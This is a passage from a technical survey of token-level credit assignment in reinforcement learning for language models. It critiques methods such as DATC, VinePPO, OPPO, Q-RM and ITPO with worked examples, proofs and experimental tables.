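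A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. Chen and colleagues prove that the token amounts add up to the sentence's reward (Proposition B.6) and conclude that they are "a valid reward signal for policy-gradient optimization" (Corollary B.8). Here "valid" means only that the amounts can serve as rewards in the usual formulas. Because they depend on the finished response, using them with reward-to-go would cause the same errors as using attention shares or Shapley values.

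The training procedure does not use them as rewards at all. According to the appendix, it turns each token's share into a weight relative to the average share and applies

$$A_t = A\,\big[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}(w_t/\bar w)\big].$$

The proof about sums therefore concerns a quantity that the update never uses. Before clipping, the weights average 1, as in PEPO, but clipping can change that average. For example, limits of 0.5 and 2 would turn weights of 3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 into 2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.875.

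Training the token network raises another problem. Chen and colleagues train it together with the policy, whose loss they write as $-\mathbb{E}[A_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)]$. If the network learns by reducing this loss, then in a good response it should shift weight to tokens that are already almost certain, because their log-probabilities are closest to zero, even though the policy has least to learn from them. In a bad response, it should shift weight to the least likely tokens. Both shifts lower the loss without improving the policy.

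The experiments used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, S2T-RLHF won about 53% of comparisons with ordinary PPO training and lost 36.5%. Against SCAR, it won about 48% and lost 43.1%. The policy trained with S2T-RLHF also moved further from the reference model than the one trained with ordinary PPO, so some of the difference may reflect a larger total change.

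### Weights from the reward model's gradients

*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives its weights from an optimization problem. Its method, DATC, checks for each token whether GRPO's upcoming update would raise the reward model's score.

A reward model reads each token as a vector. Its gradient shows how the score would change if that vector moved slightly, and from this DATC estimates the effect of putting any other token $b$ in the same place. Let $C_t(b)$ be that estimated effect compared with the average over the policy's own choices. If the policy gives token $b$ the probability $p_t(b)$, the credit for the written token $y_t$ is

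$$d_t = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big[p_t(y_t)\,C_t(y_t) - \sum_b p_t(b)^2\, C_t(b)\Big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation GRPO uses for its advantages. A positive $d_t$ means that making the token more likely should raise the score. The weights are

$$w_t = T \cdot \mathrm{softmax}_t(A\,d_t/\tau).$$

The update reinforces high-credit tokens most in a good response and penalizes low-credit tokens most in a bad one. The temperature $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are, and the experiments kept each weight between 0.25 and 4 times the average.

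Hu and colleagues prove that, among all non-negative weights that average 1, these weights maximize the predicted gain in reward minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from uniform weights. Uniform weights, which GRPO uses, are among the options, so the predicted gain is never lower than GRPO's. This result is stronger than a proof that the sum is preserved, because it compares the effects of two updates.

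However, the prediction comes from a simplified model that keeps the response fixed, treats the logits (the scores behind the token probabilities) at each position as independently adjustable, and uses a linear approximation of the reward. In a real update, a different early token leads to different later text, and changing one position's logits alters many others through the shared parameters. Replacing one word with another can also be too large a change for a linear approximation. The theorem doesn't cover the average update over many responses or where training ends up.

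In the counterexample, *a* succeeds more often than *b*. Suppose the gradient wrongly indicates that *a* is harmful and *b* is helpful. DATC then gives *a* less weight in successes and more in failures, and does the opposite for *b*, which is the pattern of weights that reversed their order. If the gradient is correct, the weights swap, and the signal for *a* doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. DATC thus pulls the average update towards the reward model's local estimate and away from the outcomes of complete responses, whether or not that estimate is correct.

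The table compares DATC with GRPO on two tests in which a judge compares the model's answers with reference answers. Figures are win percentages, and those for DATC are averages over three runs with standard deviations:

| Starting model | AlpacaEval: GRPO | AlpacaEval: DATC | Arena-Hard: GRPO | Arena-Hard: DATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 37.4 | 49.6 ± 1.1 | 28.5 | 39.3 ± 1.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 72.8 | 73.7 ± 1.6 | 73.6 | 74.9 ± 1.4 |
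| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 9.7 | 12.6 ± 0.9 | 2.8 | 5.1 ± 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 21.6 | 27.1 ± 1.3 | 8.4 | 9.4 ± 0.6 |

The improvement is clear for three of the four starting models on AlpacaEval. For the instruction-tuned Qwen3 model, the differences are within one standard deviation. DATC needed 6–9% more GPU time than GRPO.

As a control, Hu and colleagues shuffled DATC's weights within each response, which kept their average and spread but assigned them to random tokens. The base Qwen3 model's AlpacaEval score fell from 49.6% to 32.6%, below the 37.4% it reached with GRPO's uniform weights. Preserving the average weight was therefore not enough, and DATC's gain depended on which tokens received the larger weights.

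## Credit as the change in expected reward

The shuffling test on DATC showed that uneven weights help only if the larger ones fall on the right tokens. The most direct measure of what a token contributes is how much it changes the expected reward:

$$c_t = V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t),$$

where the value of a finished response is its reward $R$. In the two-token example under the uniform policy, the value is 0.55 at the start, 0.6 after A and 1 after AC. The credits in AC are therefore +0.05 for A and +0.4 for C, which add up to $R - 0.55$. In AD, A keeps its +0.05 and D gets −0.4, so the mistake alone takes the blame. Apart from the starting value, these are the token rewards of RUDDER's optimal redistribution.

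If the values are exact, $c_t$ is the token's exact advantage. Appending $y_t$ to $h_t$ always gives the prefix $h_{t+1}$, so $V(h_{t+1})$ is the expected reward after choosing $y_t$, and $V(h_t)$ is the average of that expected reward over the tokens the policy might have chosen. Multiplying each $g_t$ by its credit $c_t$ therefore gives the correct gradient.

Crediting each token with the change in expected reward also removes noise that reward-to-go cannot. The first token's update is $0.5 \times 0.05$ if the model writes A and $-0.5 \times -0.05$ if it writes B. Both equal the true gradient of 0.025, so the variance is zero. With the full reward minus 0.55, the variance is 0.020, because the first token's update also depends on which second token the model happens to sample.

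### Credit depends on the policy

Like RUDDER's optimal redistribution, these credits depend on the current policy and have to be re-estimated as it changes. In the earlier case where the model writes C after A only 20% of the time, A's credit is −0.07, which becomes misleading once the model learns to write C. Zhang points out that changing the action a token is compared with also changes what its credit measures.

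Old credits can still be used as token rewards without changing the best policy, if the learner adds them up. In this case they total 0.57 for AC and 0.07 for BC, each 0.43 below the original reward. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove more generally, in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, that if the token rewards are the advantages of any fixed policy $\mu$, every policy's expected total falls by the same amount, $J(\mu)$, so the best policy stays the same.

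Their Theorem 6 also allows for errors. Let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared error of the estimated advantages on some set of data, and suppose training finds a policy $\hat\pi$ within $\varepsilon_{\text{alg}}$ of the best expected total under those estimates. Then

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \le 2H\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon} + \varepsilon_{\text{alg}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps. $C$ measures how well the data cover the possible behaviour. It is the largest ratio between how often some policy reaches a given state and action and how often they occur in the data.

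Jia and colleagues show that action values can fail as token rewards if $V(h_t)$ is not subtracted. For example, if the reward for AC were 0.55 instead of 1, the action value of A under the uniform policy would be 0.375. Rewarding each token with its action value would then give AC a total of $0.375 + 0.55 = 0.925$ and BC a total of $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, although AC has the higher response-level reward.

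### Sampled continuations: VinePPO

The simplest way to estimate a value is to let the model finish a partial response several times and average the rewards. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) does this at each step of a mathematical solution. It samples $K$ continuations from the current model (nine by default) and uses their average reward in place of PPO's value network. The model does not train on these continuations.

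With fresh samples and no clipping, the update is correct on average for any $K \ge 1$. The estimate for the earlier prefix is a valid baseline because it does not depend on the token being judged, and the estimate for the later prefix is correct on average.

Giving all tokens in a reasoning step the same credit, the value at the end of the step minus the value at its start, saves computation. The average update stays correct if the text so far determines where each step ends, for example when steps end at line breaks. Methods that choose the boundaries after seeing the whole response, such as RREDCoT, need a separate argument that the average update is correct.

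The variance of a credit estimate depends on $K$, the number of continuations sampled per prefix. If a prefix leads to success with probability $v$, the average of $K$ outcomes has variance $v(1-v)/K$. A credit is the difference between two such averages, so its variance is about $2v(1-v)/K$ for a step that changes $v$ little. The full reward minus the exact value has variance $v(1-v)$. Compared with that, the credit's variance is about twice as large when $K=1$, about equal when $K=2$, and about 22% as large when $K=9$. In the experiments, accuracy rose as $K$ went from 1 to 3 to 9.

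Kazemnejad and colleagues trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model (RhoMath) and a 7-billion-parameter model (DeepSeekMath) on the GSM8K and MATH problems. Every method trained on 64 responses per question, and VinePPO used the settings they had tuned for PPO. The table compares what VinePPO needed to reach PPO's best accuracy:

| Model | Reduction in training steps | Reduction in time | Slowdown per step |
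|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 9 times | 3.0 times | up to 5 times |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 2.8 times | 1.51 times | up to 2 times |

They then checked the 7-billion-parameter model's value estimates on MATH against averages of 256 continuations. PPO's value network came within 0.05 of these averages at most 65% of the time, and VinePPO did so 70–90% of the time. VinePPO's average of nine samples cannot come within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5, because the nearest possible averages are 4/9 and 5/9. Its high figure must therefore come largely from prefixes where the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

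A second test, more directly about credit, compared five possible next steps from the same prefix. For most of training, PPO's value network picked the best step about as often as chance, while VinePPO did much better. Yet the network explained 70–90% of the variance in returns, which is usually a sign of a good fit. A network can thus predict which responses will succeed but fail to identify the better next step.

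### Updating the value with Bayes' rule: OPPO

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*, estimate values without sampling continuations. They assume a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so the value of a prefix is its probability of success. By Bayes' rule, each token multiplies the odds of success by a ratio:

$$\frac{V(h_{t+1})}{1-V(h_{t+1})} = \lambda^*_t\,\frac{V(h_t)}{1-V(h_t)}, \qquad \lambda^*_t = \frac{P(y_t \mid h_t, \text{success})}{P(y_t \mid h_t, \text{failure})}.$$

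In the two-token example, we can treat each reward as a probability of success. The model writes A first in 54.5% of successes and 44.4% of failures, a ratio of 1.23. Multiplying the initial odds of success, 0.55/0.45, by this ratio gives odds of 1.5, or a probability of 0.6, which matches the expected reward after A.

OPPO approximates both probabilities in the ratio because neither is directly available. For the numerator, it puts the correct answer in the prompt and uses the probability a model then assigns to the token. For the denominator, it uses the token's probability without the answer in the prompt. The scoring model can be the model being trained, which requires one extra forward pass per response, or a larger frozen model. The starting value comes from the share of correct responses in the group.

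#### The error from the second approximation

Ordinary probabilities cover successes as well as failures, so the denominator is wrong even if the numerator is perfect. In the example, the ratio for A is $0.545/0.5 = 1.09$, and the estimated value after A is 0.571 instead of 0.6. The credits in AC are 0.021 and 0.118 instead of 0.05 and 0.4. This contradicts the paper's claim that a perfect scoring model recovers the exact recursion.

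Another form of Bayes' rule, with the ordinary probability in the denominator, avoids the problem. It gives the exact update $V(h_{t+1}) = \lambda_t V(h_t)$, which here is $1.09 \times 0.55 = 0.6$. OPPO's version keeps the estimate between 0 and 1 when the scores are inaccurate, but it shrinks credit most when success is likely. If a mistake cuts the probability of success from 0.95 to 0.475, the credit should be −0.475, but OPPO's formula gives −0.045. Li and colleagues say the gap between the two formulas is largest near a value of 0.5, but it keeps growing as the value approaches 1.

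They also prove that weighting the evidence $\log \lambda_t$ by $V(1-V)$ lowers the variance if the $g_t$ are uncorrelated. This is unsurprising because $V(1-V)$ is never above 0.25, and cutting the learning rate to a quarter of its value would also lower the variance without improving the credit.

The estimates may work better in practice than in this example. On 200 mathematics responses, the credits summed to $R$ minus the starting value with an average error of 0.007, and the intermediate values were well calibrated. But the credits can have the correct total even if they are split incorrectly between tokens.

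#### What OPPO trains on

OPPO modifies these credits before using them. It keeps the size of each credit but makes the sign positive for every token of a correct response and negative for every token of a wrong one, then normalizes over the group. In AD, the sign change turns A's credit from +0.05 to −0.05. The modified credits serve as token weights, and the proof about the sum of the original credits does not apply to them.

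The change of sign can do harm even with exact values. Suppose token *a* leads to success 80% of the time and token *b* 60%, and the model writes *a* 90% of the time. The value is 0.78, so the credits are +0.02 and −0.18. After the change of sign, the average signals are

$$a:\ 0.02 \times (0.8 - 0.2) = 0.012, \qquad b:\ 0.18 \times (0.6 - 0.4) = 0.036.$$

The update favours *b*, the worse token. With fixed success rates, training settles where the model writes *a* only 75% of the time.

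In the experiments, however, the change of sign was essential. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

| Method | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8 | 54.0 | 46.4 |
| OPPO without the change of sign | 71.8 | 51.0 | 43.0 |
| OPPO using $\log \lambda_t$ alone | 73.6 | 55.0 | 46.5 |
| OPPO | 76.0 | 58.5 | 49.5 |
| OPPO with a 32-billion-parameter scoring model | 77.4 | 60.0 | 51.3 |

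Without the change of sign, the reward rose quickly and then fell after about 150 steps, as the model learned to write tokens that merely correlated with the answer. The verifier's outcome protects against such errors in the estimated credits. The full method's gain over $\log \lambda_t$ alone suggests that the running value is useful as a weight, despite being a poor estimate in theory. OPPO's gain over GRPO was largest on long responses. On MATH-500 responses of more than 1,024 tokens, OPPO scored 62.8% and GRPO 52.0%, while on the shortest they were less than one point apart.

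### Log-probability ratios

A third estimate compares the probabilities that two models give to the same token. It starts from the objective with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. Let $V^*(h)$ be the best expected reward, after the penalty, that any policy can reach from prefix $h$, with $V^* = 0$ once the response is complete. If token $v$ earns $r(h,v)$ and leads to prefix $h'$, the best policy is

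$$\pi^*(v \mid h) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid h)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(h,v) + V^*(h') - V^*(h)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The policy favours tokens with a high reward and a good future, and $V^*(h)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid h_t)} = r_t + V^*(h_{t+1}) - V^*(h_t).$$

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, use this identity to interpret direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The log-ratios over a whole response add up to $R - V^*(h_1)$. DPO assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. For two responses to the same prompt, $V^*(h_1)$ cancels in that difference, so DPO can fit the log-ratios directly to the preferences.

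The log-ratio is again a change in value, but the value belongs to the best penalized policy, not the current one. The table shows how much this matters in the two-token example, with a uniform reference model and $\beta = 0.5$:

| Token | Exact credit, uniform policy | OPPO before the change of sign, perfect numerator | Log-ratio of the best penalized policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.021 | 0.108 |
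| C after A | 0.40 | 0.118 | 0.255 |
| D after A | −0.40 | −0.264 | −0.545 |
| B | −0.05 | −0.024 | −0.138 |
| C or D after B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A's log-ratio is more than twice its exact credit because the best policy usually follows A with C. Credits from the best policy have the advantage of not going out of date as the model learns. When $\beta$ is small, always choosing the token with the highest log-ratio leads to the best response.

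#### Why preferences do not determine token rewards

Preferences depend only on the total reward of each response. People prefer the same response whether C gets a reward of 1, or A gets 0.6 and C gets 0.4. More generally, adding the change in a potential to the token rewards leaves both the preferences and the best policy unchanged, if the potential is zero at the end. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every such family of equivalent rewards contains one that can be written as a log-ratio. The log-ratio is therefore a convenient representative of the family, but not necessarily the true reward of each token.

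The logits are also ambiguous, because adding the same number to every logit at a prefix leaves the policy unchanged but changes any action values read from the logits. Log-probabilities don't have this ambiguity because they are normalized.

The evidence that DPO learns useful token credit consisted mainly of examples. In one, the researchers took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and inserted a wrong salary and a wrong job level. The log-ratios of a 2.8-billion-parameter model changed mainly at the two errors. The researchers described this evidence as early and qualitative.

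Methods such as RTO use the log-ratios of a trained DPO model as token rewards for a second round of training. If the log-ratios replace the original reward, they preserve the best policy for the reward the DPO model learned, along with any mistakes in that reward.

#### Q-RM: from log-ratios to logits

*Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that DPO's token rewards depend too closely on how likely the model is to write each token, so a wrong token can get a high reward if the model is confident in it. The paper's method, Q-RM, trains a separate model that gives each token a logit $Z(h_t, y_t)$, which is used as an estimate of the action value.

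The derivation starts from the same identity, with normalized log-probabilities. It then removes the normalization, on the assumption that the best policy is almost deterministic, and replaces a term that varies between pairs of responses with a constant. The resulting model predicts that people prefer response $y^w$ to $y^l$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,[\bar Z(y^w) - \bar Z(y^l)] - \gamma\big),$$

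where $\bar Z$ is the average logit over a response, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\gamma$ is a constant (here not a discount).

This loss no longer determines how a response's score is divided among its tokens. The earlier split, which gives 0 for A and 1 for B and assigns the remainder to the second token, has the same averages as giving the whole reward at the end, so the loss is the same for both. But Q-RM updates each token using only that token's logit, and with this split the model learns to write B. Normalization would have ruled out the shift.

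Chen and colleagues also prove that a logit minus its average at a prefix equals the optimal action value minus its average there. The proof omits $\beta$, which only changes the scale. The result holds for the logits of the ideal model, but training with the simplified loss may not find them. They also warn that the model learns relative scores from the loss, while training uses these scores as absolute returns.

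Q-RM nevertheless did well in the experiments. A 70-billion-parameter reward model guided a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with these percentages of correct answers on the first attempt:

| Reward model | GSM8K, PPO | MATH, PPO | GSM8K, REINFORCE | MATH, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score per response | 66.3 | 27.2 | 67.6 | 29.6 |
| DPO log-ratios | 68.7 | 27.4 | 68.5 | 26.6 |
| Q-RM | 72.2 | 33.0 | 72.1 | 34.5 |

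With PPO, Q-RM reached the accuracy of response-level scores on GSM8K using about a twelfth of the samples. The comparison is probably unfair to response-level scores, because the PPO runs used a discount of 0.9. At that discount, a reward 100 tokens away counts for less than 0.003% of its size, so a score at the end has almost no effect on the training of early tokens. Q-RM's version of PPO avoids this delay by using each token's logit directly. Q-RM's gains under REINFORCE, for which the paper lists no discount, suggest that the discount doesn't fully explain the improvement.

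### What estimation errors do

Let $\hat V$ be an estimate that depends only on the prefix, with error $e(h) = \hat V(h) - V(h)$. If the last credit uses the actual reward, the credits add up to $R - \hat V(h_1)$, however wrong the values in between are. The best policy stays the same, and training with reward-to-go still has the correct average gradient. If each token's update uses only its own credit, the average update is off by

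$$\mathbb{E}\big[g_t\, e(h_{t+1})\big].$$

This is zero if the error is the same for every candidate token. In the example, A is worth 0.1 more than B, so an estimate that overrates B relative to A by more than 0.1 reverses the update. Using each token's own credit thus removes the most noise but depends most on accurate values. The consequences for each estimate are:

| Estimate | What the credits add up to | Average update from each token's own credit |
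|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | $R$ minus the sampled starting value | Correct, because the errors average zero |
| PPO's value network | $R$ minus the predicted starting value | Wrong if the errors favour some tokens |
| OPPO before the change of sign | Estimated final value minus the starting value | Wrong if the errors favour some tokens |
| DPO log-ratios | The learned reward minus a constant | Reflects the best policy for the learned reward, not the current policy |

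### The case against token rewards

If broadcasting already gives the correct gradient, token rewards may be unnecessary. He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, argue for this view. Their Theorem 1 supposes that every token has a true but unknown reward, which depends only on the prefix and the token, and that the response-level score equals the discounted sum of these rewards. Then

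$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(y') \mid y' \text{ starts with } h_{t+1}\big]\Big],$$

so the trainer needs only the score of complete responses. The proof is the reward-to-go argument in reverse, adding the rewards of earlier tokens back into each token's update, and it is correct.

A corollary extends the result to REINFORCE-style methods, including GRPO, because the reward of the sampled response is an unbiased estimate of the inner average. However, for GRPO, He et al. treat division by the standard deviation as a change of learning rate, and this treatment fails for small groups such as the pairs in the running example.

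They say that an algorithm has "the capability of token-level modeling" if its gradient estimate is unbiased. By this definition, broadcasting has the capability however noisy it is. In the two-token example, all three estimates are unbiased, but reducing the standard error of the first token's update to half the true gradient takes about 610 responses with the full reward, 128 after subtracting the average, and one with exact credits.

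The paper's own Theorem 2 also supports this view. He and colleagues look for a baseline that reduces the variance and, after a simplifying assumption, arrive at the value of the prefix. Each token's multiplier is then the expected reward after the token minus the expected reward before it, which is $c_t$. Their proposed method, TRePO, estimates these differences from sampled continuations, as VinePPO does. They expect TRePO and PPO to have an advantage over GRPO if the value estimates are good enough. So they argue that separate token *rewards* are unnecessary, which does not weaken the case for finer *credit*.

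Estimating finer credit requires generating more text. For a response with ten equal steps, nine continuations from the start of each step contain about as much text as 50 complete responses. Training on 50 ordinary responses instead would divide the variance by 50. Which is better depends on how much compute it takes to train on a response compared with generating one, and on how many steps no longer affect the outcome. The VinePPO experiments used the same number of training responses for every method, so they show that VinePPO needed fewer updates and less time, but not that it needed less generated text.

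### Outcome and process supervision

Jia and colleagues study a related problem, learning from a fixed dataset of $n$ responses written by a known policy. Outcome supervision gives the total reward of each response, and process supervision also gives the reward of each step. Their method learns a reward function for single steps by fitting the sum of its predictions to the observed totals by least squares. The predicted step rewards can then be passed to any algorithm that needs them.

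Their Theorem 1 bounds the error in any policy's expected reward by a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\mathcal{R}$ is a finite set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one, and $C$ now compares the new policy with the one that wrote the data. Process supervision also depends on $C$, so Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is no harder statistically, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps.

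The result is surprising because errors at different steps could cancel in the total. The proof relies on different paths meeting at the same state. If errors before and after that state cancelled on one path, they would show up in the total when the first part of one path was joined to the second part of another.

In text, two different prefixes never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing DPO, that covering every state and action therefore means covering every complete response. For example, if the new policy makes each token in a 100-token response 10% more likely than the old policy did, $C$ is at least $1.1^{100}$, or about 14,000. The theorem still applies, but its bound can be too loose to be useful.

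The polynomial factors also matter because, for a fixed error, the number of responses the bound requires grows with the cube of the number of steps, so ten times as many steps require a thousand times as many responses. Real methods may need far fewer, but the theorem does not rule out process supervision saving a lot of data.

This theorem and that of He and colleagues assume that the step rewards add up to the outcome reward. Human step labels often contain information that the outcome reward lacks. If a solution reaches the right answer through a faulty step, a checker gives it a reward of 1, while a person may mark the step as wrong. No way of splitting the checker's reward could supply that judgement. He and colleagues would include it in the response's score, which restores their assumption but changes the objective.

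## Whether rules with proofs train better models

Direct comparisons between allocation rules give conflicting evidence on whether rules with guarantees about the best policy or the average update train better models than rules without them. One comparison fits the theory well, but in another, a rule without a guarantee beats broadcasting in every setting.

### RED against attention-based credit

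Reward-to-go gives the correct average update with RED's prefix-only token rewards, but not always with attention-based credit (ABC), which needs the finished response. The researchers behind *RED* trained the same models with both. The table shows reward scores and, in the last two columns, GPT-4's margin of wins over losses against the model before reinforcement learning:

| Task, model and method | Before training | Reward at the end | ABC | RED | GPT-4 margin: reward at the end | GPT-4 margin: ABC |
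|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, LLaMA, PPO | −1.845 | 1.455 | −0.428 | 3.475 | 2.0 | −3.0 |
| Nectar, LLaMA3, PPO | 2.513 | 3.965 | 2.482 | 5.625 | 12.5 | −24.5 |
| Nectar, LLaMA, RLOO | −1.845 | −0.079 | −0.724 | 0.253 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| TL;DR, LLaMA, PPO | −0.051 | 0.218 | 0.151 | 0.222 | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| TL;DR, LLaMA3, PPO | −0.096 | 1.883 | 1.682 | 1.986 | 59.5 | 57.0 |
| TL;DR, LLaMA, RLOO | −0.051 | 0.202 | 0.197 | 0.205 | 12.5 | 0.0 |

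ABC scored below the undivided reward in all six comparisons. On question answering (Nectar), LLaMA3 scored slightly lower after training with ABC than before. On summaries, the gaps in reward were small, and GPT-4 rated ABC above plain PPO for LLaMA. Two of the GPT-4 results do not add up to 100% (ABC in the first row and the undivided reward in the last), so those margins could be off by several points.

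The theory would predict this, but the researchers suggest another explanation, that attention weights may not reflect what the reward model rewards. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations because RED and ABC differ both in what they measure and in when they can measure it. The RLOO rows are another reason for doubt, because unless this version of RLOO used the token rewards separately, the gap of 0.65 between RLOO and RLOO with ABC on Nectar only shows how much scores can differ by chance.

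RED did not always train a better model either, despite its guarantee. In the task with separate scores for helpfulness and harm, one version of the trainer maximized half the difference between the two. With LLaMA3 and PPO, this combined score was 7.66 for the undivided reward and 7.50 for RED. RED made the answers safer but lowered their helpfulness score from 14.42 before training to 14.24.

### Broadcasting, random shares, a judge and learned credit

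In March 2026 Wang and colleagues compared several allocation rules on conversations, where the unit of credit is a turn. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters tutored in mathematics, helped to write documents or gave medical recommendations, and a 14-billion-parameter model played the user. The scores are the task result in percentage points minus a charge for length:

| Credit for each turn or token | Tutoring: RLOO | Tutoring: GRPO | Writing: RLOO | Writing: GRPO | Medical: RLOO | Medical: GRPO |
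|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting | 21.8 | 21.4 | 35.3 | 37.3 | 61.2 | 61.7 |
| Random shares, equal on average | 24.0 | 20.7 | 33.5 | 36.0 | 60.8 | 58.6 |
| Shares from a language-model judge | 22.6 | 22.6 | 37.2 | 37.2 | 62.0 | 60.6 |
| Log-ratios for each token (PRIME) | 21.5 | 24.5 | 37.2 | 34.0 | 55.9 | 53.1 |
| Log-ratios summed over each turn (ITPO) | 26.1 | 23.5 | 39.1 | 39.9 | 63.5 | 63.1 |
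| Shares based on those sums (Norm-ITPO) | 29.3 | 26.8 | 39.6 | 37.9 | 66.1 | 68.7 |

PPO with a learned value network and no other rule for splitting the reward scored lower than GRPO with broadcasting on all three tasks, with scores of 20.1, 36.4 and 54.8.

Norm-ITPO has no guarantee for its updates, yet it beat broadcasting in all six settings, both with the length penalty and on the task result alone. The shares assigned by the judge also have no guarantee, and they beat broadcasting in four settings and lost in two, although Wang and colleagues describe the judge as a stable improvement.

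The random shares are a useful control. If every conversation has $K$ turns, a random share averages $1/K$ whatever the model wrote. Without a baseline, the average update is therefore the broadcast update divided by $K$, so random shares keep the right direction on average but add noise. Even when all conversations in a group earn the same reward, their turns get different shares and therefore non-zero advantages. Random shares beat broadcasting in only one of six settings.

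Response length accounts for part of the score differences, because the scores include a penalty for each token. The paper gives this penalty as 0.000005 per token, but the reported scores fit one ten times as large. On tutoring with RLOO, Norm-ITPO led broadcasting by 7.5 points, of which 3.4 came from more correct answers and the rest from shorter responses. The table has no error bars, so a gap of a point or less is weak evidence of a real difference.

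### Tokens or whole actions

PRIME and ITPO use the same kind of log-ratio, but ITPO sums it over each turn. The sums did better in five of the six settings above and on all three tasks with PPO. Yang, Gan and colleagues (August 2026) isolate the unit of credit more carefully in *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for 150 updates on three kinds of task: household chores in a text simulation (ALFWorld), purchases on a simulated shopping site (WebShop) and questions that require a search engine (Search-QA).

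Their method, TASPO, weights GRPO's advantage. A separate language model reads successful attempts at the same task and writes guidance. The trainer then measures how much this guidance would have raised the probability of what the policy wrote. In the action-level version, it averages that change over the tokens of an executed action and gives the whole turn one weight. The alternative is to set weights token by token. With the same guidance and training budget, the success rates (exact-match accuracy for Search-QA) over three seeds were:

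| Weights | ALFWorld | WebShop | Search-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 74.2 | 63.3 | 36.4 |
| For each token | 79.7 ± 2.9 | 72.1 ± 3.9 | 42.9 ± 1.7 |
| For each action | 86.3 ± 1.4 | 78.1 ± 2.6 | 43.4 ± 1.2 |

If the ranges are standard deviations, the advantage of action-level weights is about 3.5 standard errors on ALFWorld, 2.2 on WebShop and 0.4 on Search-QA. With three seeds, only the ALFWorld result is reasonably reliable.

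TASPO's weights average 1 over a trajectory and lie between 0.6 and 1.4. Yang and colleagues prove that these constraints preserve the sign and average of the advantage, but acknowledge that the gradient's direction can still change. Under the assumptions of the earlier bound on reversals, weights in this range could reverse the order of two actions whose success rates differ by less than 40 percentage points.

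The proof cannot explain the results, because the same constraints hold whatever guidance the method uses. On ALFWorld, the success rate was 76.9% with generic advice about the task, 79.2% with a random successful attempt, 81.1% with the most similar successful attempt, and 86.3% with guidance matched to the attempt under review. The quality of the information mattered at least as much as the unit of credit. The guidance also gives TASPO an advantage over GRPO that has little to do with allocation, since GRPO has no guidance from a second model.

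These numbers may be unreliable. The paper is an unfinished draft that leaves two settings blank in its main text and marks its main results as awaiting verification. It gives GRPO's ALFWorld score as 74.2% in one place and 75.0% in another, and it lists identical Search-QA and WebShop scores for one earlier method on two different models.

### Comparing the credits themselves

Training is an indirect and expensive test of credit. Ielanskyi and colleagues instead compared the credits that four methods give to the same text. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote one solution to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, and the researchers cut each solution into at most 40 segments. As a reference they sampled 20 continuations from every boundary and used the change in average reward, which took about 80 GPU-hours. The other three methods took half an hour of GPU time or less:

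- Leave-one-out measures how much a segment changes the probability of the text that follows it.
- Gradient attribution measures how sensitive the probability of the written text is to the segment's tokens.
- RREDCoT measures the change in the probability of the reference answer and solution.

Leave-one-out and gradient attribution agreed closely with each other, while RREDCoT was closest to the sampled values, particularly late in the solutions.

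RREDCoT had a large advantage because it was the only one of the three low-compute methods with access to the correct answer. Gradient attribution also uses the size of a gradient, which is never negative, so it cannot distinguish a helpful segment from a harmful one. Its low correlation with signed changes in value is therefore unsurprising.

The reference is noisy as well. When the chance of success is 50%, the difference between two averages of 20 samples has a standard error of 0.16. If the value rises evenly from 0.5 to 1 over 40 segments, each segment adds only 0.0125. Late in a solution, the outcome is often nearly certain, so the noise is much smaller, which may be why the agreement improves there. Shorter continuations would take less compute but would bias the reference, because Ielanskyi and colleagues found that cutting continuations off discards many that would have reached the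 right answer.

A rule whose estimates agree with sampled values may still train a model poorly. As in the two-token example, RREDCoT's normalization can turn even exact changes in value into an update that favours the wrong token. The study tests whether the estimates are accurate, but not whether the trainer turns them into sound updates.

### Low-rank fine-tuning as a confounder

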